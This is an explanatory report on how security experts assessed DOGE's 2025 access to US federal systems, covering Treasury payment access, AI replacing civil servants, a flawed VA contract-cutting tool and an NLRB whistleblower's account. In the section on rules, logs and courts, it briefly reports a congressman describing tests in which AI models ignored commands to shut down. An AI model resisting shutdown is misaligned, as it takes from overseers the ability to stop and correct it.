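# Security experts on DOGE's access to US federal computer systems

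## DOGE's access and the first warnings, January and February 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the Trump administration's cost-cutting and technology initiative, which the businessman Elon Musk led in early 2025. President Trump created it on January 20, 2025 with Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"*. The order renamed the United States Digital Service the U.S. DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it to carry out an 18-month agenda. It also required each agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney.

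The order required agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. It also required the DOGE Service to follow "rigorous data protection standards," but did not define them. The temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, the date Trump had set, according to Mion's *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). In practice, DOGE had already shut down late in 2025, according to Williams's *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (2026).

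Suppose an engineer wants to change the program that checks federal payments before the money goes out. The engineer can write the new code, but a second person has to review and approve it. This rule, called separation of duties, prevents anyone from making a sensitive change alone. The system also records who did what and when in an audit log. If payments go wrong next month, someone can trace the fault to that change and those two people.

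Administrative access can defeat both protections, because it lets a user change the system, its other accounts or its security settings. An engineer who has it might create a second account, use it to approve the change, and delete the log entry. Ordinary write access is more limited and lets a user change or delete data. Read-only access lets a user view data and often copy it, but not alter anything. Much of the dispute in February 2025 was about which kind of access DOGE staff had.

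### The *Foreign Policy* essay

On February 11, 2025, the magazine *Foreign Policy* published *DOGE Is Hacking America*, by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, and Davi Ottenheimer, a vice president at the data infrastructure company Inrupt. Schneier reposted it on his blog two days later under the title *DOGE as a National Cyberattack*. Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that the United States may have suffered the most consequential security breach in its history, and that it happened "through official orders."

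They start with the Treasury, where people associated with DOGE had reportedly gained access to the computers that handle about $5.45 trillion a year in federal payments. Next, they say that DOGE staff without security clearances accessed classified data at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and possibly copied it. (Trump's order gave DOGE access only to unclassified systems, so it would not have covered this.) They describe the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds personal data on millions of federal employees, as "compromised," along with Medicare and Medicaid records. They add that someone had sent partly redacted names of CIA employees over unclassified email, that DOGE staff were reportedly feeding Education Department data into AI software, and that DOGE had begun work at the Department of Energy.

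Schneier and Ottenheimer, though, worry less about the access than about new servers and code that nobody appeared to have tested, and most of all about the removal of the career officials who had run the safeguards. By replacing those officials with inexperienced operators, they argue, the administration was dismantling the auditing, change tracking and incident response that would detect misuse. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an audit log works only if someone independent of the user will read it and can act on it, and a second approver protects a payment system only if that approver can refuse. Without those people, the software may keep running exactly as before but no longer provide that protection.

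Their evidence that this had happened is weaker. They name no official whom the administration removed and no system whose logging had stopped. The best-documented departure of those weeks was that of David Lebryk, a career Treasury official. In a letter of January 31, Senator Wyden (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, cited press reports that Lebryk had resigned abruptly after a confrontation over DOGE's access to the payment systems. His resignation is a serious sign, but it is not enough to show a "systematic dismantling".

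The essay sorts the dangers under three headings:

- System manipulation: outsiders can change how a system operates and also alter the audit trail that would show the change.
- Data exposure: they can copy personal and transaction records, and also the architecture and security settings of the systems themselves. A copy of the payment system's technical blueprint would be useful to an attacker long after DOGE's accounts had closed.
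- System control: they can alter the core systems and the mechanisms that decide who may log in, while switching off the tools that detect such changes. Schneier and Ottenheimer rank this highest, because it affects the infrastructure on which every later operation runs.

In their essay, Schneier and Ottenheimer compare DOGE's access to the Chinese government's 2015 breach of OPM. That breach affected about 22.1 million records, including background-check files, according to The Record's *As DOGE teams plug into federal networks, cybersecurity risks could be huge*. Such data can help a foreign service identify intelligence officers. Schneier and Ottenheimer write that foreign spies spend years getting in and hide their tracks, whereas DOGE staff worked in plain sight and got the highest levels of access immediately. The comparison is a fair guide to how valuable the data is, but not to the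 harm done by February 2025. A foreign government took the files in 2015, whereas the essay describes a higher chance of another such theft and offers no evidence that any foreign government had yet obtained anything through DOGE.

The authors want the government to revoke unauthorized access and restore proper authentication, then reinstate monitoring and change management, and finally audit every change made to the systems during the period. They think the second step will probably require a complete system reset, because a compromised system is so hard to clean. If a user could have edited the logs, as they fear, an auditor can't rely on them to show that nothing else changed, so the safe course is to rebuild from a trusted copy. If the logs turned out to be intact, most of the reason for a reset would be gone. The authors don't explain how the Treasury would reset systems that, by Wyden's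 count, make more than a billion payments a year.

### What the claims rested on

Schneier and Ottenheimer had no inside view of these systems, and for the most part they write as outsiders, attributing the Treasury access, the use of AI at the Education Department and an unauthorized server at OPM to reports. The server story came from a lawsuit in which federal employees alleged that Musk had installed a server at OPM without any security vetting, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity, government experts are aghast at security failures in DOGE takeover*.

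The most serious technical claim came from Wyden. Schneier and Ottenheimer write that, according to the senator, his office had learned that DOGE staff could modify the programs that verify federal payments, access the keys that secure transactions, and alter audit logs. Wyden had posted on January 31 that sources told his office DOGE had "full" access to the payment system, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *Musk's DOGE Gets Access to Social Security* (2025). His letters to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were more careful. In the first, sent the same day, he asked whether DOGE had access at all. In the second, dated February 7, 2025, he relied on reporting by the magazine *Wired* that a DOGE technologist could rewrite payment code, and he asked Bessent for the access logs. He did not allege in either letter that anyone could alter the logs.

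The essay is inconsistent about whether DOGE workers changed the systems. Early on, it says they have "possibly installed and modified software." Some paragraphs later, it states as fact that "by modifying core systems" they have left vulnerabilities behind for Russia and China, though nothing in between supports the stronger claim.

### Was it a cyberattack?

The label caught on quickly. A day after the essay appeared, *DOGEgeddon* (2025), an episode of The CyberWire's daily security podcast, opened with the question of whether DOGE was a cyberattack against America. In Stanford Law School's *Suing DOGE*, Mark Lemley, a law professor at the school who was suing over the access, called it "arguably the worst hack of the United States government in history."

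Most people use "cyberattack" to mean that somebody gets into a system without permission, but officials had given DOGE its access. Schneier and Ottenheimer concede this in their first sentence, where they contrast the breach with "a sophisticated cyberattack," but they later call DOGE's people "the attackers."

It is unclear whether DOGE's access violated federal anti-hacking law. In *Musk Poses Cybersecurity Risks*, Jeffrey Vagle (2025) examined the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access "without authorization" and access that exceeds authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who used valid credentials to search a license-plate database for an improper purpose, the Supreme Court held that bad motives don't turn permitted access into a violation. So if the administration had authorized what DOGE staff did, the statute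 might not apply to them. Vagle thought the government would find this hard to argue, because the authorization would have to be very broad and even an agency director doesn't normally have authority for full administrative access to everything. Trump's order is very broad about which systems DOGE could enter, but it doesn't specify whether "access" includes the power to change them.

Bradley Moss, a lawyer who specializes in national security and clearances, told CyberScoop that no federal employee should let anyone in without specific written authorization, and that the president's order "does not suffice."

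The essay's argument does not need the word "cyberattack." After an intrusion, the people who run a system have to find out what the intruder copied and changed, and whether they can still trust the log. They face the same work if an authorized person has copied data to unknown machines and installed untested code. A former federal cybersecurity worker, whom CyberScoop did not name, said the OPM and Treasury systems had "become untrusted" and that returning them to their January 20 state would take a lot of work. The amount of work depends on the controls, because a vetted user with read-only rights and a complete log leaves very little to clean up. The dispute is therefore about whether the controls were missing, and "cyberattack" mostly distracts from that question by suggesting an intent to do harm.

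Ottenheimer did suggest such an intent in *DOGE Is Hacking America*, a post about the essay on his blog, flyingpenguin. He speculated that DOGE's claims about the government might be a test of public reaction to planned future actions. He gave no evidence about DOGE to support this, and the essay is better for leaving it out.

There is also a strong constitutional objection to restricting DOGE's access, which is that the president runs the executive branch and may choose who works on its computers. The objection reached the courts within days. On February 8 Judge Paul Engelmayer ordered that only career Treasury employees could use the payment system, as Roll Call reported in *Trump administration pans judge's order limiting Treasury system access* (2025). The Justice Department answered the next day that the order shut out even Treasury Secretary Bessent. Its lawyers wrote that "basic democratic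 accountability" requires politically accountable leaders to supervise every agency's work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump challenges order barring DOGE from Treasury*. They also saw no basis for treating political appointees differently from civil servants, JURIST reported in *Trump DOJ asks court to lift order limiting DOGE access to Treasury* (2025).

An elected president's authority to appoint DOGE's staff answers the claim that outsiders had seized the government's computers. Limiting access to career staff would also be an odd way to secure a system, since they can misuse data too. But the president's authority doesn't answer the security complaint. A bank's owner may hire any teller he likes, but he still has a second employee check a large transfer. Vagle makes the same point when he writes that special government employee status should not bring DOGE staff automatic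 privileges on sensitive systems. The Justice Department itself acknowledged that Treasury's senior leaders "do not ordinarily need to access or receive data from such systems," in a filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *DOGE Treasury Data Block Wrongfully Limits Bessent, DOJ Says* (2025). A president can decide who gets an account, but someone still has to vet that person, limit the account to the job, log its use and review the log. Trump appears to accept this in his own order, which refers to "rigorous data protection standards."

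### Schneier's interview and the other experts

Schneier put the case more calmly in *DOGE Is Putting the Country's Data and Computing Infrastructure at Risk*, an interview that Harvard Kennedy School published on February 19, 2025. "My concern is less with their goals and more with their tactics," he said. He said a foreign government could break into the computers DOGE had modified or go after the copies DOGE had made, and might find access easier because the government had dismissed security staff. He also explained why unclassified data can be dangerous. USAID's files name people abroad who work with the United States, some of them already at risk of arrest. Treasury's files show what the government pays to judges, police officers and elected officials, which could help someone who wanted to coerce them. He argued that the administration should worry too, because giving foreign governments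 a full view of the Treasury and OPM would not advance any of Trump's goals.

Asked whether DOGE was taking the necessary precautions, Schneier replied, "We know they're not." His evidence was that DOGE was moving too quickly to be secure. That is a reasonable inference from long experience, but elsewhere in the interview he admitted that "we don't know the full extent of what is going on." His remark that the audit systems had likely been compromised was also an inference, and he cited no particular case.

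Others had warned about DOGE's access before the essay came out. Jason Kikta, a former official at US Cyber Command, told The Record on February 3 that this could become the largest breach of government systems ever, "by orders of magnitude." He was worried that outsiders didn't know what computers DOGE staff were plugging into OPM's network, whether those machines had WiFi, or whether they left the building at night and joined a coffee shop's network. Marc Rogers, a security researcher, said that a copy of federal data on a machine the government doesn't control is a much easier target than the federal system it came from.

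Marshall Heilman, who runs the insider-risk firm DTEX, saw a danger that any organization would face during simultaneous mass layoffs and fast hiring. He also pointed out, in Axios' *Insider threats loom as Elon Musk's team gains swift government access* (2025), that the government has no mandated system for monitoring insider threats on its unclassified networks, as it does on classified ones. Trump's order opened unclassified systems, so part of the weakness was there before DOGE arrived. Chinese hackers had also already breached the Treasury. Wyden's January letter mentions this recent breach, in which they reached the emails of Janet Yellen, then its secretary.

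In *Elon Musk's DOGE job cuts present security threats, experts say* (2025), Rex Booth, the security chief at the software company SailPoint and a former White House adviser, told IT Brew that some of the concerns were less dire than they appeared. "If everything's a crisis, nothing's a crisis," he said. But he had no doubt that hostile states were looking for ways to exploit the upheaval. He and Kikta disagreed about how likely the worst outcome was, and in February 2025 neither had the facts to settle it.

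### What the officials answered

Musk responded by posting that he was "1000% more trustworthy" than bureaucrats and fraudsters who might be misusing people's Social Security numbers, and that he and his staff had no interest in personal data. The White House insisted that Musk's staff had done nothing illegal, and Bessent said that he had personally vetted the Treasury hires, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's IT makeover concerns hit fever pitch* (2025). None of this quite answers the experts, who were asking about controls that work even when someone has misjudged a person's character.

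The more substantial reply was that DOGE could view the payment systems but not change them. By February 3 the White House had described the access as "read-only." On February 4 Jonathan Blum, a Treasury official, wrote to Wyden that staff working with Tom Krause, the software executive who led the DOGE work there, would have read-only access to the payment systems' "coded data." He compared this to the access auditors get, and wrote that the review was not causing the Treasury to suspend or reject any agency's payment instructions. Two days later Bessent told Bloomberg that there was "no tinkering" and that the DOGE team "can make no changes."

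Read-only access, if that was all DOGE had, would have addressed two of Schneier and Ottenheimer's three dangers, manipulation and control. It would have done little about the third, since a user who can read data can often copy it. PYMNTS's *Treasury: Musk Has 'Read Only' Access to US Payment Systems* noted at the time that Blum did not specify in his letter whether DOGE staff could reach or edit the underlying software.

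*Wired* soon contradicted that assurance. It reported on February 6 that Marko Elez, a 25-year-old DOGE engineer, had held read-write access to two payment systems from as early as February 1, and that the Treasury had cut it back to read-only on February 5. In a February 12 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Wyden and his fellow Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jack Reed quoted statements that Treasury officials had filed in the states' lawsuit. Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner at the bureau that runs the payment systems, swore that Elez had briefly held read-write access to one of them and could change source code in a "sandbox," a separate environment for testing.

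Gioeli also swore that the access was broader than the bureau had given any single person before, and that it carried an "insider threat risk." That weakens Blum's comparison with auditors, whose access to live data Gioeli described as "significantly limited." A second official, Vona Robinson, described a plan for Krause and Elez to help agencies pause certain foreign aid payments, which is quite different from the "operational efficiency assessment" in Blum's letter.

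Within a week of the interview, Bessent's "can make no changes" had proved wrong, because Elez's account had allowed changes, at least for a short time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later said this access had been granted by mistake. Gioeli's statement did not confirm the press reports, which Wyden had repeated, that Elez had made "extensive changes" to the payment code. The bureau was still conducting its forensic investigation of Elez's access when the senators wrote.

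## Schneier and Sanders on AI in place of civil servants, 2025

The day before *Foreign Policy* ran the essay on DOGE's access, *The Atlantic* published another that Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) starts from a Washington Post report that Musk's group was running sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official who was tracking the group told the Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines."

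That was one unnamed official's interpretation of DOGE's intentions. The White House and DOGE did not respond to requests for comment. A week later, Axios noted in *DOGE's "AI-first" strategy courts disaster* that nobody at DOGE had publicly discussed using AI to replace the employees it had just laid off. So the *Atlantic* essay is mostly a warning about where such a plan would lead.

Schneier and Sanders object to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, replacing the officials who turn law into practice. They accept AI as a tool of government, and point out that the Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, including one to help assess disaster damage and another to look for fraudulent Medicare and Medicaid billing.

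A president's order often has little effect until those officials change what they do. If a president wants a benefits agency to turn away more applicants from some disfavored group, thousands of caseworkers have to cooperate. Some will ask a lawyer whether the order is legal, some will stall, and a few will refuse or call a reporter. Schneier and Sanders call this resistance "ballast." If software decided the claims, someone could turn more of those applicants away "with a single prompt change," by rewriting the software's instructions, and no caseworker would have to agree. An immigration agency could pick new targets in the same way, and a regulator could stop examining a favored company.

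They add that the companies building the models would also gain power. A company can alter how its model behaves without the public noticing, and it has reasons to please a president. Musk had founded one of these companies, xAI.

### Could rules, logs and courts do the same job?

The argument depends on software doing what it is told, which isn't always the case. The House Oversight Committee's transcript of a June 5 hearing, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records the Republican Scott Perry describing tests in which AI models had ignored commands to shut down. Schneier mentions similar stories in his written statement for that hearing, *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025). But such disobedience can't replace a caseworker's conscience, because it has no particular connection to whether the order was lawful. A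 company could train its model to refuse unlawful instructions, but an executive who disliked the refusals could then switch to another model.

A reader of Schneier's blog raised another objection in a comment on Schneier and Sanders' *AI and Civil Service Purges*, a repost of the essay. The reader argued that much of what steadies the government is procedure rather than people, and that if software speeds up the procedure, Congress has to write narrower laws. The objection has some merit, since an agency that used software to deny benefits because of race would break the same laws as one that used caseworkers. A saved copy of the instruction given to the software might even be better evidence than a plaintiff could ever get about the private motives of a thousand employees.

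Still, anyone with the administrative access to rewrite the instruction may also be able to delete the saved copy. Courts act only if somebody sues, and a company has no reason to complain if a regulator's software quietly stops selecting it for inspection. Courts also act late. At the hearing, Representative Summer Lee said Michigan had to refund $21 million to residents after an AI system wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud. Her colleague Suhas Subramanyam said some people had gone bankrupt defending themselves by then.

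Officials' discretion isn't always a safeguard either. It lets them resist unlawful orders, but also stall lawful ones or treat applicants unfairly on their own initiative. Voters who elect a president to change a policy can reasonably object when the agencies don't change it. Schneier and Sanders concede part of this, writing that AI could in theory let new leaders swiftly carry out their electorate's wishes. Schneier also told the committee about Horizon, British software that falsely flagged hundreds of frauds at rural post offices. People lost their jobs, and there were suicides. He said humans can make the same mistakes, only more slowly.

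The part of the argument that holds up is mainly about the number of officials involved. A large workforce protects the public more because many officials must know about an order before it takes effect than because each has good judgment. Automation can remove that protection even if the software makes fewer errors than the staff did.

At the hearing Schneier sketched a design in which an AI handling benefit applications could approve the easy ones but never reject anybody. People would decide the hard cases and review the AI's work, and might give it more responsibility if it did well. This would stop an administration from cutting off a group with one instruction. An administration could still speed up approvals for its friends, unless the reviewers also checked who was getting the easy approvals.

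### Training on records and processing them

The February essays also raised a separate worry about the data itself, and here it matters what DOGE was doing with the AI.

Training a model on records means adjusting its internal numbers so that its output fits those records better, and the model can memorize some of the records in the process. Researchers have extracted private data from trained models, as Schneier told the committee. There is no simple way to delete one person's file from a trained model, as there is with a row in a database. In his written testimony, he calls the result "a permanent, untraceable record of the data."

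A model processes records when, for example, someone pastes a document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The model uses the records to produce an answer, but its weights don't change. The main risks are that the operator may keep copies of what users send on the computers that run the model, and that the answers may reveal private facts or be wrong. An agency can limit much of this risk with a good contract and its own secure servers. But an operator that keeps the records can later train a model on them if the contract allows it.

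In a Washington Post story, which ran in the Daily Herald as *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, two people with knowledge of the DOGE team's work at the Education Department said the team had used AI software, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service Azure, to go through the department's spending. The data included internal financial records and personal information about people who manage grants.

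Schneier and Sanders describe this correctly in *The Atlantic*. Schneier and Ottenheimer write in the *Foreign Policy* essay a day later that DOGE staff were "reportedly training AI software on all of this sensitive data." That is a much more serious charge, and the Post's story doesn't support it.

The department's spokeswoman, Madi Biedermann, answered that there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on," as quoted in *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025). Her answer does not establish who could see the records or whether anyone kept them. Frazier holds that AI can improve the government, but that improper use of it violates the Privacy Act, the main law on federal agencies' handling of personal records. *DOGE's grab of personal data stokes privacy and security fears* (EPIC, 2025) reproduces a passage from a later Post report saying that feeding data into closely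 guarded, in-house AI programs may be legal. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, told the Post that this still makes inappropriate access more likely, whether intentional or not.

### Schneier's testimony to Congress

Schneier was the Democrats' witness at the June 5 hearing. In *Hearing on the Federal Government and AI* (2025), he wrote that they had asked him to talk about DOGE and the risks of feeding government data into AI, while the other speakers mostly talked about "how cool AI was."

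Schneier's written testimony describes a "DOGE approach" in which DOGE's people were combining agencies' databases, weakening the security around the data, using AI on it, and handing control over access to private companies, especially the data-analysis firm Palantir. His main example was a planned Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tool that would give access to all of the agency's data. Press reports indicated that Palantir employees were working on it without a signed contract to set the security terms.

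Schneier gives the most attention to the pooling of agency records, and this is the best part of his testimony. A thief who steals one employee's password gets one agency's data if agencies keep separate records, but may get everything if the records are merged. AI makes this worse by removing much of the labor of searching huge collections of records, which used to limit what a thief or a government could do with them. Pooling also spreads errors. DOGE's people had claimed that Social Security was paying people more than 150 years old, which Schneier attributed to a misreading of how an old programming language handled dates. He warned that in a pooled system, a mistake like that could make someone lose several benefits at once.

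Schneier is less careful about what had already happened. He opens his testimony by stating that DOGE employees had exfiltrated data "in order to, in part, train AI systems." He cites no source for this, and where he lists AI among the four features, he describes only processing. He also writes, again without a source, that DOGE's people had "consistently removed access controls and audit logs." When Representative Maxwell Frost asked about reports that DOGE was feeding government data into Grok, xAI's chatbot, Schneier answered more accurately that nobody outside knew what the data was or how DOGE was using it.

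Schneier also told members to assume that foreign adversaries already had copies of everything DOGE had taken. That is a sensible assumption, and security teams often plan on it, but it isn't evidence of theft. He cited only one foreign attempt, a set of blocked logins that a whistleblower had alleged at the National Labor Relations Board.

Nor did he ask for new AI laws. Existing laws already protected the data, he told Representative Shontel Brown, and DOGE was bypassing them.

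Republican members did not dispute any of this or ask him about it in their questions. Early in the hearing they voted 21 to 19 to set aside a Democratic motion to subpoena Musk. John McGuire praised DOGE's "outstanding work in identifying waste, fraud, and abuse." William Timmons called the national debt the greatest threat to national security and credited DOGE with getting agencies' systems to communicate, which Schneier considered a security risk. Timmons saw it as the main benefit and wanted AI to build on it. The next day the committee's Republicans issued a summary, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that called for faster and responsible adoption of AI.

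Another witness, Linda Miller, a former GAO official who runs a fraud-detection company, gave a better reply. She argued that criminals and foreign states already have Americans' personal data, and that old privacy laws mostly stop agencies from sharing the records they need to catch fraud. If she is right, keeping the databases apart now hinders fraud detection more, and protects people less, than it used to. But stolen data goes out of date, and Schneier had argued that a spy with continuing access to pooled data would receive constant updates. Miller agreed with Schneier about replacing staff, answering "Absolutely not" when asked whether AI alone could replace federal workers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, said that recent White House guidance to agencies was already meant to address the security concerns.

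Schneier also testified that AI was "not ready to take over for humans." That judgment was about the models of mid-2025 and gets weaker as models improve. Better models don't weaken the argument in *The Atlantic*, because software that follows instructions more reliably gives more power to whoever writes the instructions.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

On June 6, 2025, the day after the hearing, ProPublica described in detail how DOGE used AI to choose what to cut. In February, Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former service members, has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined its DOGE team on March 17 and had a working tool the next day. The tool applied the label "MUNCHABLE" to contracts that the department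 could supposedly do without.

The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's total value. In the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable". The first pass wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases.

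The instructions for the second pass told the model to spare "direct patient care" but didn't explain what a hospital needs to provide it. ProPublica found in a companion analysis that the model had flagged internet service for VA offices. It also flagged maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any information about that contract. The model marked more than 500 contracts as work the department could do itself, despite the department's hiring freeze.

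The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Officials might have canceled the same contracts without the tool.

Lavingia admitted the flaws, telling ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed the deadline and the older models that the VA had under contract. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and nobody canceled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and he called the exercise a "commonsense precedent."

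It is unclear how much protection that review gave. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. For cuts that DOGE had proposed before Lavingia arrived, staff had to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to do it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

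The VA tool is a small-scale example of part of the mechanism Schneier and Sanders described, though it did not replace any civil servants and so can't confirm their fears. One section of its instructions corrected earlier mistakes, all of them contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought he had probably added the section after someone at DOGE complained that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough." Those few lines changed the standard for every contract the tool then read. The career staff who checked the list were the main protection against a bad standard.

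### AI in government after DOGE

Sanders and Schneier returned to the subject in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, published on the website Tech Policy Press on September 5, 2025. They write that DOGE had saved little money and produced few working examples of automation, but they blame the aims of the people in charge rather than the technology. They worry that Americans on the left will reject AI because of DOGE and the big technology companies, and they compare rejecting it to "unilateral disarmament."

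Schneier and Sanders argue that under other leaders, AI could translate government services, help immigration judges with their backlog, and do a first review of the documents in Social Security disability claims. About 30,000 Americans a year die waiting for decisions on those claims. They contrast this with DOGE's plan to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They note that Ireland has used people to clean up its old laws without a partisan agenda, and that AI would suit that kind of work.

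The VA case partly supports Sanders and Schneier. Haste and vague criteria would have spoiled the results with any model, and Lavingia's colleagues seem to have wanted a longer list of cuts. But the invented $34 million values were also a failure of the technology, and a well-meaning administration using the same models could have got them too. The distinction between good and bad leadership is also less clear here, because a senior VA official raised a use of AI close to what Sanders and Schneier recommend. In March 2025 the official wrote to DOGE about using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims, which took 130 days on average.

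Their September argument is also in some tension with the one they made in February. If AI lets a president redirect an agency with one instruction, a system built by a careful administration will pass to a successor who may not be careful, and electing better leaders doesn't solve that problem. Sanders and Schneier therefore also ask for public disclosure of how agencies use AI, as in Canada, and for legally backed ethical rules enforced by independent inspectors. They acknowledge that the Trump administration had already fired independent inspectors general, so these protections would have to be harder for a president to remove than the existing ones.

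## The whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board, from March 2025

Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), reported the foreign logins that Schneier mentioned to Congress. In February, Schneier and Ottenheimer had argued from outside the government that DOGE was dismantling the controls that detect misuse. Berulis swore that he had found missing logs, disabled monitoring and signs that somebody had copied sensitive files at his agency.

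### What the board's files contain

The board is an independent agency that investigates unfair labor practices and runs the secret ballots in which workers decide whether to unionize. Its case management system, NxGen, holds lists of union activists, witness testimony, internal notes on open cases, home addresses and Social Security numbers, according to an NPR story that MPR News ran as *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*. It also holds business secrets that companies hand over during a dispute. An employer who obtained the files could read a competitor's plans or learn which workers had spoken to investigators.

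Musk had a stake in these files because former SpaceX employees had filed a complaint with the board, and SpaceX had sued the board, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional. Sharon Block, a former board member, told NPR that if DOGE "really did get everything," Musk had information about the government's cases against him. Musk had said he would recuse himself from anything involving his companies. This conflict of interest is a good reason to insist on complete logs, but it isn't evidence that Musk received any files.

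### What Berulis swore

Berulis signed his declaration on April 14, 2025. His lawyers sent it to the Senate Intelligence Committee and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). Berulis had almost two decades of IT experience and had held a top-secret clearance. He never dealt with the DOGE staff directly. His superiors told him what DOGE had demanded, and he pieced together the rest from traces in the board's systems.

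In the last week of February, Berulis's supervisor told the IT team that DOGE was coming and that its engineers wanted to know what software the board used and whether it kept its data in the cloud. On or around March 3, Berulis writes, "we saw a black SUV and police escort" enter the garage, and building security let the DOGE staff in. They spoke to only a few employees and never introduced themselves to the IT staff.

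The same day, an assistant chief information officer told Berulis on a call that he had been instructed that DOGE staff were to get "tenant owner" accounts, the highest level in the board's Microsoft cloud, and that nobody was to keep logs or records of the accounts' creation. Someone with such an account can read, copy and alter almost anything, and can hide or delete logs. Berulis's own top privileges were lower than these, and he had to give a reason each time he wanted them and got them for an hour at most. The board also had accounts designed for auditors, which couldn't be used to change anything without approval, but the suggestion that DOGE use those was "not open to discussion."

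If those were the instructions, the board gave up its main protections before anyone had opened a file. That would be a serious security failure even if DOGE took nothing. But Berulis heard the instructions secondhand, and he says he had no way to tell which accounts DOGE used or when they were created.

On March 4 he and two colleagues discussed a storage access key that someone had set to expire soon after use and the record of a "container," a sealed-off environment for running programs. A lead developer later told him that the development teams never used containers. On March 5 he found that a monitoring tool was switched off and that the records of new network resources had a large gap. The next day he noticed that mobile users no longer needed a second login check, which he had never seen before. Someone had also changed login rules that were more than a year old, without documentation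 or approval. By March 10 he had found an interface open to the public internet and several alerting systems switched off.

One account name began with "DogeSA". Berulis writes only that the name suggested someone might have created the account for DOGE and later deleted it. Anyone with the right privileges could have chosen that name. He also concedes that the board had too many generic administrative accounts whose use nobody reviewed. One of these might have been enough to make at least some of the changes, which weakens his later claim that only someone with higher privileges than almost the whole IT office could have done all this. He bases that claim on the office having just three comparable accounts, all closely audited, whose activity didn't match these events.

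Berulis's most important observation was that gigabytes of data left NxGen, followed by a similar spike in traffic leaving the board's network, without the matching inbound traffic that routine software updates produce. He put the amount at around 10 gigabytes, which is a great deal of text but a small part of the more than 10 terabytes of historical data that, according to NPR, the board holds.

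Berulis inferred that the data leaving the network had come from NxGen. The inference is reasonable, since the sizes were similar and NxGen's unusual activity "lined up closely" with the outbound spike. But he didn't see the contents, and he says he doesn't know which files left, where they went, or whether compression made the amount look smaller than it was. On March 17 the network team reported that it could not analyze the outbound traffic, because the tools were missing or misconfigured. According to Berulis, the board's chief information officer reviewed the evidence with him and concluded that case data was probably involved.

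On or about March 11, Berulis also noted that someone with an IP address in Primorskiy Krai, in the far east of Russia, had tried to log in more than 20 times in the days after DOGE got access. All the attempts failed, but apparently only because the system blocks logins from abroad, so Berulis inferred that the person had a correct username and password. He added that the attempts used a new account linked to the other DOGE activity, and that many came within 15 minutes of DOGE engineers creating the accounts.

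If that is right, somebody either stole the passwords almost immediately or got them from someone who had them. But the claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that he couldn't tell which accounts were DOGE's or when they were created, and he doesn't explain how he made the connection. An internet address also shows only where traffic appears to come from. His lawyers overstated the point when their cover letter described "near real-time access by users in Russia," since by his own account nobody got in.

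In the week of March 24, the board's head of IT security decided to report the matter to US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, which can collect forensic evidence on site. Berulis writes that he wanted the report partly because the team could establish whether the events were connected. On April 3 or 4, he and the security head learned that "instructions had come down" to drop it. Berulis does not say who gave them. A response team arriving in late March might have answered many of the questions that are still open.

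Berulis's lawyers also reported a threat that is not in his sworn declaration. On April 7, while they were preparing the disclosure, someone taped a note to the door of his home. It referred to the disclosure and came with drone photographs of him walking in his neighborhood. The lawyers wrote that they did not know who had done it and could "only speculate" that somebody with access to the board's systems was involved.

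Berulis's conclusion is more cautious than those of many people who later quoted him. He writes that the missing logs make it impossible to prove exactly what data left the agency, but that the evidence as a whole points to a breach with an insider's help. He asks for an investigation to test that conclusion.

### NPR's experts and Krebs's comparison

NPR published the story on April 15 and reported that 11 technical experts from other agencies and private companies had reviewed Berulis's material. Those it quoted found the evidence alarming but were cautious about assigning blame. Russ Handorf, who had worked on cybersecurity at the FBI for a decade, said there was "no way to definitively prove who did it" without an investigation. Another researcher said it would be hard to verify the events fully without access to the board's systems. The experts could judge whether Berulis's evidence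 looked like a breach, but they could not independently check for anything he had missed.

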